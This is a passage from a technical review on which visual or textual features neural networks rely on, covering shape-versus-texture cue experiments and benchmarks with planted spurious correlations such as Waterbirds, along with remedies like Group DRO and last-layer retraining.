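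The mislabelled datasets show that a network can learn from non-robust features alone. AT-AT adds evidence that shifting a network towards these features changes its behaviour on a task unrelated to adversarial error. This evidence is weaker than the word "causal" suggests, because a new training method can also change other properties of the network. If the result holds more widely, adversarial training has another drawback besides lower clean accuracy, since it makes training images easier to reconstruct.

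### Learnable features and features in use

Training on altered data can show that a network is able to learn a feature and that the feature alone is enough for a given accuracy, but not how much a normally trained network relies on it. In ordinary photographs, the robust and non-robust features of a cat both predict the label "cat", so a network can reach 95% accuracy with many different mixtures of the two.

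The shifted-label set comes closest to an answer because its robust and non-robust features indicate different labels. After training on it, the network of Ilyas and colleagues gave the correct label, which the non-robust features indicate, on 43.7% of test photographs, and the shifted label, which the robust features indicate, on 16.2%. Engstrom and colleagues cited this as a sign that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. But in Nakkiran's version, with a smaller network and an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, the network gave the correct label on 23.7% and the shifted label on 40.4%. With an ℓ2 attack, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Which kind of feature a network relies on more evidently depends on the network, the attack or both. PGD may also make the non-robust pattern stronger than it is in any natural photograph, which would make the network more likely to rely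 on it.

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks gives some indirect evidence about networks trained on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from this set also tended, after normal training, to be fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. That would make sense if normally trained networks use the same fragile features, but a correlation across five architectures doesn't show how much of their accuracy depends on those features. To estimate that, an experimenter has to remove a feature from the test images of a network trained on ordinary photographs and measure how far its accuracy falls.

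## Experiments that remove or swap visual cues

A *cue* is a visible property of a picture that can indicate its class, such as shape, texture or colour. The best-known experiment swaps cues. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another but keeps the first picture's contours. They made 1,280 images from 16 everyday categories, including a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and four networks to name the object.

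Their score, the *shape bias*, ignores answers that match neither cue. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, it is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The networks tended to classify by texture, labelling the cat as an elephant.

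Geirhos and colleagues attributed networks' reliance on texture to the training data rather than the architecture. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%. A network that sees only patches 9 pixels wide had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted images. Small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so standard training does little to make a network learn overall shape.

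The further claim that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust is less well supported. Training on both ordinary and repainted images lowered an error score over 15 kinds of corruption from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained only on repainted images scored 77.3, despite its shape bias of 81%, so the variety of the training images may explain the gain better than shape bias does.

These results are dated, since they come from networks designed in 2015 or earlier. Still, the conclusion that CNNs are biased towards texture remained the usual view until researchers began to question the images used in the experiments.

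### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the textures also contain colours and contours. For the texture of a manufactured object such as a bottle, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies side by side. A network that outputs "bottle" may therefore have detected the outline of a small bottle.

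Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, while the shape occupies only part of the image. This favours texture, because CNNs add up local evidence from the whole image. In a 2018 control experiment that partly supports this objection, Geirhos and colleagues confined the texture to the object's silhouette and found a weaker texture bias, although they considered those images harder to interpret.

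The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape. In another control, participants told to ignore shape and report the texture still showed a substantial shape bias, but they used the same icons.

The textures may have been hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name both cues in the conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. This difference probably explains some of the preference for shape that people showed in the 2018 experiments.

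### Preference and reliance

Even perfect conflict images would measure only *preference*, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. *Reliance* is how much accuracy the network loses on ordinary images when one cue is missing. A network can prefer one cue but rely more on the other.

Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for a clear matching texture and 2 for a clear matching shape. When both cues are clear but conflict, it always chooses the texture class, so its shape bias is zero. Suppose also that 100 ordinary photographs all show a clear shape, but only 60 are close enough to show a clear texture. If texture is removed, the correct class still gets 2 points and the others none, so the network labels all 100 correctly. If shape is removed instead, the network has evidence for only 60, so it relies more on shape for these photographs even though it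 chooses texture when the cues conflict.

In the 60 photographs where both cues are clear, the network can still answer correctly when either one is removed, so a removal test would miss its use of both.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on shape, texture and colour with 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. To remove shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall outline, or *global shape*, but can leave a head or a wheel intact. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shape of such parts, or *local shape*. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths fine patterns while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

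They checked these changes on 800 ImageNet images with two measures of texture (variation in brightness within small windows, and energy in high spatial frequencies) and two of shape (similarity of edge maps, and correlation of brightness gradients). An unaltered image scores 1 on each. After bilateral filtering, the texture measures fell to 0.55 and 0.49, while the shape measures stayed at 0.74 and 0.86. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left both texture measures at 1.00 and cut the shape measures to 0.21 and 0.15. Each change therefore mainly affected its target, but shuffling reduced shape more than filtering reduced texture.

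Twenty people classified the altered images, this time by clicking written category names, with a "not clear" button for images they couldn't recognise. The table gives the share of original accuracy that people and networks kept.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
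| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when its images were broken into small pieces than when they were smoothed. Longer training with heavier data augmentation removed much of that weakness without changing the architecture. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, did about as well as a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches across the whole image. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and that the 2018 experiment may have detected their reliance on local shape instead.

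How much a network relies on each cue depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and remote sensing images. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape, while those for medical images depended more on colour, which often carries diagnostic information in stained tissue or skin, though not in chest X-rays, which are grey. Networks for remote sensing images lost the most accuracy when texture was removed, probably because fields and housing estates seen from above are repeating patterns with no characteristic outline. Texture is evidently a core feature in some tasks, so using it there isn't an error.

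### Problems with shuffled images

Shuffling removes shape, but it also adds straight edges where squares meet. The texture measures could not detect these added edges because Burgert and colleagues capped the measures at 1. In a separate control, they laid the edges from a shuffled image over the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept 55% and 34%. Shuffling clearly reduces accuracy beyond the effect of the lines, but the lines alone could account for about half of the standard network's loss and two-thirds of the other's. The control is imperfect because the lines also interrupt the object's contours.

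A network may also fail on a shuffled image because it was not trained on anything like it. Modern training makes such images less unfamiliar, since one augmentation, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and others erase parts of the image. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between augmented training images and their test images may affect their results, so the rise from 28% to 62% may not be due entirely to a change in which cues the network uses.

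The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. The network can probably lose some of the evidence in such images without changing its answer. Across all of ImageNet, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing texture therefore reduced accuracy more than the 80% in the table suggests, although separating a thousand classes is also harder than separating 16. Removing local shape did more damage than removing texture in 88% of classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls.

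The table counts a network's answer as correct only if its probability exceeds 0.5. If the top answer counts regardless of probability, the standard ResNet-50 keeps 36% without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75%, almost the same as people. The most important cue is the same under both scoring rules, but the best CNN clearly trails people only under the stricter one.

### Removing equal amounts of information

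In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) respond directly to the problem of image changes that differ in strength. They point out that accuracy can fall either because the network relied on a cue or because the change destroyed more information about the class. They also show that moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measures used in 2025, although the object remains just as recognisable.

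Their remedy puts both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The *Semantic Degradation Index* of an altered set of images is

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If blurring halves J, the index is 0.5, and the blur should be compared with a shape distortion that also halves J. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to disrupt texture and *grid distortion*, which stretches and bends the image, to disrupt shape. At similar index values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion, so by this measure CNNs do rely more on texture than on shape.

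Jiang and colleagues also replaced both transformations, so the matching may not have caused the reversal. In a pilot test at fixed settings, without matching, the five CNNs already kept an average of 68.3% under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Bending an image leaves neighbouring parts joined, so it may spare much of the local shape that shuffling breaks up. Blur softens contours as well as texture. The index depends on the hand-designed measurements, and Jiang and colleagues fitted its reference space to the same 800 images they then altered, so it may partly measure any departure from those exact images. They state that their conclusion holds only for the transformations, models, data and measurements they used.

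The dispute is partly about which small-scale details to call texture and which to call local shape. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, and allowed that it may contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues count some of this texture as local shape. All three sets of results are consistent with a standard CNN that depends heavily on small-scale detail and much less on the overall outline.

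### Showing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues measure how well a network recognises each cue by itself, rather than putting cues in conflict or removing them. They criticise the shape bias score because it is a ratio, so a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. This problem affects the 2018 images. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose any of their normal labels, they named the shape in only 4% of images and the texture in 21%.

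Their replacement has 6,000 images. Ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, appear as white contours on black, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, appear as rearranged patches of surface. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A network scores 1/r on an image if it ranks the correct class r-th, so second place scores 1/2. The network's sensitivity to each cue is its average score on that cue's images, and its texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of both averages.

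For a standard ResNet-50, the texture preference was 0.77 on the old conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' view that the old figure exaggerates the preference for texture. But the new score is close to even partly because ten of the classes were picked for their outlines and ten for their surfaces, so it can't show which cue matters more across ImageNet.

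Measuring preference and sensitivity separately weakens the evidence that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. On the conflict images, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s appeared to prefer shape much more than the baseline did. On the new images, their preference did not differ significantly from the baseline's, and they were no more sensitive to either cue. A preference ratio can rise because a network has become worse at using texture, even if it has become no better at using shape. Texture features can also be robust. For example, a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel value cannot erase a zebra's stripes.

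### Models trained with language

Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, rely on shape more than the early CNNs did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models released in 2023 and 2024 on the 2018 conflict images. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%. The CLIP network that many of them use to process images scored about 60% on its own.

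Newer evidence also links language to shape, though it comes from image networks rather than current vision-language models. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP and found a significant shape preference in all three with their new images, but a clear preference in only one with the old images. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, also preferred shape, so language can't be the only cause. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape when language guides an image network's training, measured on conflict images made from a smaller version of ImageNet. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images also lean towards shape, and that the balance varies greatly between object categories.

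The wording of a question can shift a model's preference between shape and texture without retraining. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on how often its answer matched either the shape or the texture. The model must have had access to both cues throughout, so its answer to a single prompt does not show every cue it can use.

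## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Cue-removal tests can't fully separate a network's reliance on a cue from its unfamiliarity with altered images. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by controlling the training data. They make one feature agree with the label in most training images, then test the network on images of the same kind in which the feature and label often disagree. If accuracy drops on the images where they disagree, the network was probably using the planted feature as a shortcut.

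### Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a scene of land or water. The label is the type of bird, and the background is the spurious feature. *SAGE* (2026) lists the sizes of the four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, in the training set and in the validation set, which is held back for choosing training settings.

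| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. In the validation and test images, half the birds of each type are on the wrong background.

A classifier that uses only the background would label 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, an accuracy of 95%. It would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. A classifier that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group would have a lower average accuracy on the training data, but its worst-group accuracy would be 90%.

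Real networks use both features. A standard ResNet-50 trained for *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) scored 99.7% on landbirds on land but 57.3% on waterbirds on land. It averaged 85.8% on the balanced test images and would average 97.0% if the four groups were weighted as in the training set.

In two other common benchmarks, the correlation was already in the data, and researchers only chose which attribute to track. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature, because only 1,387 of the 24,267 training photographs of blond people show men. CivilComments has about 448,000 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The mention of a demographic identity can act as the shortcut, so researchers compute accuracy separately for comments that mention each identity.

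### What standard training learns

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested standard training with few images and very strong shortcuts. Eight of their nine datasets had 1,000 images each. The spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, either in both classes (the symmetric versions) or in only one, with an even split in the other (the asymmetric versions). In both versions, the smallest group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural correlation between a follicle's size and its stage of growth.

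Worst-group accuracy on the test images ranged from 1.0% to 48.1%, and was below 10% in four of the nine cases. Yet in seven cases the network had labelled every training image correctly, evidently by memorising the few that contradicted the shortcut. One network was trained to detect breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. It scored 99.0% on validation images with the same correlation as the training images, but 55.3% on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%.

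The two networks trained to recognise blond hair did better than most, at 38.2% and 40.6%. Delzer and Bender think this is because gender is complicated to read from a face, while networks tend to learn simple features. In proofs for simplified data, gradient descent also learns the shortcut first. But blond hair is itself simple to learn, so the comparison can't show whether these networks did better because the shortcut was hard or because the core feature was easy.

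### Giving rare groups more weight

The most direct remedy is *reweighting*, which draws training images so that every group appears equally often. In Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land is then drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. The background no longer predicts the label in the training sample, so a classifier that uses only the background gets half the images wrong. Retraining Kumar's network this way, using the true groups, raised its worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 85.8%.

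*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(h(x),y)\ \big|\ (x,y)\in G\,\big].$$

Here h is the classifier and G runs over the labelled groups. If one group has a loss of 0.9 and the others 0.1, only improvements on the first group matter. In practice, the training algorithm updates on all groups and gives each a weight that grows while that group's loss is high. A classifier that uses the background can't do well on this objective unless it memorises the exceptions.

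Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO on its own failed with large networks, because they can fit every training image. Loss is then almost zero in every group, so the highest group loss is as low as the average. The networks were still inaccurate on new images from the rare groups. The researchers therefore made memorising harder with much stronger regularisation than usual, either a heavy penalty on large weights or stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

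They also added a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. The term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The term has no gradient, but it keeps the small group's weight high even after that group's training loss has fallen.

### Retraining only the last layer

Reweighting and Group DRO usually train the whole network, so their results can't show whether a network that learned a shortcut had also learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training a network normally, freezing everything except the last layer, and refitting that layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This method, called *deep feature reweighting*, gave worst-group accuracy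 similar to Group DRO's.

Suppose the network's representation contains a number b, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a number g, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer computes b + 2g and outputs "waterbird" if the sum is positive. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On balanced data, g is uncorrelated with the label, so refitting the last layer shifts the weight to b and the bird gets the right label. Refitting only changes how the last layer weights numbers that the network already computes, so it could not have helped if b had been missing. Success therefore suggests that the representation already contained the core feature and that the last layer gave it too little weight.

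However, the Waterbirds networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird classes, so they may have learned the bird features there and merely retained them while training on the biased data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to the shortcut.

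Delzer and Bender compared several remedies on their nine networks, all trained from random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the true group labels. The last column is explained below.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | Standard | Last layer | Group DRO | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
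| Smiling faces, symmetric (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair, symmetric (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Breast cancer, symmetric (hospital) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Breast cancer, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

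Retraining the last layer did little in several rows, but the core features may still have been present. To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender refitted the layer on images from the original training set, eight per group. In most cases the network already labelled all 32 correctly, so retraining had little loss to reduce. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network has not trained on. The follicle data had 93 images per group, and the network labelled only 81.6% of them correctly before retraining. The method gained 23 points on that data.

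The last column shows results for *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed. If the face is still unsmiling and only the watermark is bolder, the method adds the image to the training set with the label "not smiling". This fills the rare groups with new images and needs no group labels. The method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine cases. However, the teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, and none of the other methods had access to such a teacher.

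Delzer and Bender also tried two methods that find the shortcut's direction in the representation. One deletes the component along that direction, and the other penalises the network for being sensitive to it. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on the symmetric cancer data from 9.2% to 68.7%, more than anything in the table.

### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Labelling groups requires knowing what the shortcut is, so several methods instead use the network's behaviour to find the images that contradict it. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. This works only if the first round stops before the network has memorised the exceptions, and researchers usually choose the stopping point using group-labelled validation data.

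After training, Kumar looked for images the network might have memorised. If it handles most images by a shared rule and memorises the rest one by one, its predictions for the memorised images should change more easily when the images are altered. He therefore blurred every Waterbirds training image and flagged those whose predicted label changed. He then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained, sampling all four groups equally often.

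| Group | Share flagged | Standard | Rebalanced by flags | Rebalanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is 82% of the gain available with true labels. The recovery was uneven, and landbirds on water gained only 3.2 points out of a possible 11.9. False alarms probably explain this, since only 169 of the 462 flagged images contradicted the shortcut and most of the others were landbirds on land. Rebalancing made the shortcut less reliable, but it still worked for most training images. About 18% of the landbirds in training were now on water and about 26% of the waterbirds were on land, compared with 5% of each before rebalancing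 and 50% with true labels.

The result comes from one dataset and one training run, and memorisation isn't the only possible explanation. Kumar's blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it would wipe out much of a small bird and leave the sea behind it blue. A network that used both the bird and the background, without memorising anything, would also change its answer on images where the two indicate different labels. A perturbation that damaged bird and background equally would help distinguish these explanations.

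*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) presents another method that doesn't use group labels. It retrains the classifier on the validation images. Working without group labels is easier on Waterbirds because half the birds of each type in the validation set are on the wrong background, so the background doesn't predict the type of bird in the retraining data.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, start from the images on which a trained network gives the correct label a low probability p. Each image in a held-out part of the training set gets a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where γ controls how much the difficult images count. They then find the k directions along which the weighted representations vary most, and learn a small correction to the class scores that can use only those directions:

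$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}e(x).$$

Here f(x) is the original list of scores, e(x) is the representation and V_k holds the k directions. The method trains only the small matrix A. With no group labels, even for tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA and from 63.2% to 71.6% on CivilComments. When the correction could use every direction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached only 82.0% and varied much more between runs.

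This agrees with the result from last-layer retraining. The correction is another weighted sum of existing features, and Gourabathina and colleagues note that it can't recover a feature that the representation lacks. The 21-point gain therefore means that the representation already contained the information needed to label those birds. These networks also started from ImageNet weights.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

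An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Once the background gives the right answer with high confidence, the loss on most images is close to zero and little pressure remains to learn about birds. A *generative classifier* learns p(x|y), how likely each input is given the label, and chooses

$$\arg\max_y\ p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

To do well on this task it has to model the bird as well as the water.

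Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested the idea on five benchmarks in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. For images, they trained a diffusion model to remove noise given a class label. To classify an image, they added noise, had the model remove it once under each label, repeated this for many noise samples, and picked the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each began with a marker for the class. To classify a comment, they tried each marker and picked the one that made the comment most probable. They trained all networks from random weights and used no group labels for training or tuning.

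| Benchmark | Standard: ordinary test | Standard: shifted test | Generative: ordinary test | Generative: shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

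The shifted test measures worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17, and accuracy in the worst region in a later period on FMoW. The generative classifier scored highest on all five, though on CelebA it beat simple class balancing by only half a point. On CivilComments it gained eight points of worst-group accuracy but lost almost eleven points on the ordinary test.

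A comparison on CivilComments, which kept the architecture and number of weights the same, helps to explain the gain. A network trained to predict the label from the text had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. A network trained with the class marker at the end of each comment also modelled the text, but without access to the label, and reached 35.4%. With the marker at the start, the label was available as the network modelled the text, and accuracy rose to 61.4%. Modelling text in general did not help, so the benefit must come from modelling it separately for each class. On images, larger standard networks did no better than small ones, so the diffusion model's greater size is unlikely to explain the gain.

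The advantage depends on how consistent the core feature is. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied a simple case with labels of +1 and −1. The core feature equals the label plus random variation with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature has size B, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Many further features are pure noise. Their generative method here was linear discriminant analysis, which weights each of these independent features by the distance between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data the weights are 2/σ² for the core feature and 1.6B/0.36B² for the spurious one, so their ratio is

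$$\frac{w_{\text{spurious}}}{w_{\text{core}}}\approx\frac{2.2\,\sigma^2}{B}.$$

If B is 1 and σ is 0.15, the spurious feature gets about a twentieth of the core feature's weight. If σ is 0.6, it gets four fifths. In simulations with σ = 0.15, the generative method barely used the shortcut after 16 training examples, while the ordinary method, logistic regression, needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test. The generative method gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, so it would probably be misled by a reliable shortcut paired with a variable core feature.

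The other drawback is the computation needed to classify with these models, which Li, Kumar and Pathak call impractically high at present, especially for diffusion models.

### Larger steps during training

The *learning rate* sets how far the weights move at each training step, and practitioners usually choose it for average accuracy. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that it also affects which features a network uses. In one of their datasets, each image shows two handwritten digits. The left digit gives the label, and the brighter right digit matches it in 97.5% of training images. Networks trained with a high learning rate responded more to the left digit, while those trained with a low rate responded more to the right. They report that high learning rates also made networks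 more robust to spurious correlations across several datasets with planted shortcuts, as well as on CelebA and Waterbirds.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect of high learning rates to confident mistakes on the images that contradict the shortcut. Cross-entropy loss is about five times as high when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1% as when it gives it 40%, so a few such images can have a large influence on the weights. If this is right, a high learning rate acts somewhat like reweighting, but nobody has to identify those images first. They also argue that the known benefit of high learning rates on ordinary datasets comes partly from rare shortcuts hidden in those datasets.

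### Do large models still take shortcuts?

Most of these networks are small, and large models learn from far more varied data. But pre-training on text doesn't remove the problem by itself. Gourabathina and colleagues further trained BERT, a 2018 language model pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, on CivilComments. Its accuracy was 85.4% on average and 63.2% in the worst group. They also trained BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In that dataset, words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradicts". Accuracy was 81.0% on average and 66.4% in the worst group.

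Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied multimodal models, which take both images and text, in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Their method finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as "red", and measures how much a small move in that direction changes the probability of an answer. They first tried it on OpenFlamingo, an open model with about four billion weights, which they had trained further on images of simple shapes. One feature of these images reliably predicted the label. A second was strongly correlated with one label in training but with the opposite label in the test images.

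The method identified the direction of the second feature's effect on the model in 92% of cases. It failed on features that concerned position in the image, such as left and right. A method that looked only at correlations between image content and the model's answers identified the direction in 18% of cases, presumably because the second feature accompanied the right answer in the test images regardless of which feature the model was using. The experiment was a test of the first method, but it also suggests that a multimodal model picks up a planted shortcut much as a small classifier does.

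Janizek and colleagues then studied photographs of skin lesions. Earlier work had found that GPT-4o was about equally good at recognising malignant lesions on light and dark skin when given only the question, but that adding a few worked examples to the prompt made it better on dark skin and worse on light. Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller OpenFlamingo model. They used their method to propose visual features that the model depended on, and confirmed such dependencies by editing the images. The edited images are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the uneven change between groups, which does not prove one. No weights changed in these tests, so a prompt alone can alter which features a model relies on.

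These models are older, and their results don't establish how the largest current ones behave. Planted shortcuts are also harder to study without retraining the model. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) tests vision-language models on Waterbirds and CelebA without training them on either. Any gap between groups must therefore come from the model's original data or the difficulty of the images, neither of which the experimenter controls.

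### Unknown shortcuts and missing labels

Experiments with planted shortcuts test only for shortcuts that researchers thought of. Equal accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups shows that a network no longer depends on the background, but it could still depend on something that the groups don't separate. Delzer and Bender came across this problem by accident when they grouped images by the regions the network had used, hoping to recover the planted feature. In the cancer data, the clusters instead followed a black bar that covered part of some slides and appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, the clusters followed the colour of the background. Neither feature was labelled, so Delzer and Bender could not measure how much accuracy depended on it.

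Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Li, Kumar and Pathak measured a worst-group accuracy of 32.2% on Waterbirds after standard training, while Kumar measured 57.3% and Gourabathina and colleagues measured 69.1%. The lowest figure comes from networks that started from random weights, and the other two come from networks that started from ImageNet weights. The spread is larger than the gain reported for most remedies, so a remedy's score means little without the baseline from the same experiment.

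Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) counts Just Train Twice among the methods that depend on group-labelled validation data. Gourabathina and colleagues list the published worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice, with such tuning, as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When they ran it without group labels, it scored 71.2% and 48.3%, and the CelebA score was below that of standard training.

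In practice, labels are often available for only some groups. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that Group DRO can then leave an omitted group worse off than standard training would, though their experiments suggest this isn't the usual outcome. When they gave Group DRO the labels for one identity in CivilComments at a time, the worst group across all identities scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% under standard training.

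Even correct labels are of limited use when a group is tiny. Delzer and Bender had to choose their settings using a group with only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the symmetric smiling-face data, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true labels and 40.8% with labels from the clustering method, even though those labels were right for only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups.

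## Inspections of what trained networks represent

Unlike planting a shortcut, inspecting a trained network doesn't require researchers to guess which features it might use, but they still have to interpret what they find. Most of this work is about what adversarial training changes.

### Gradients that look like the object

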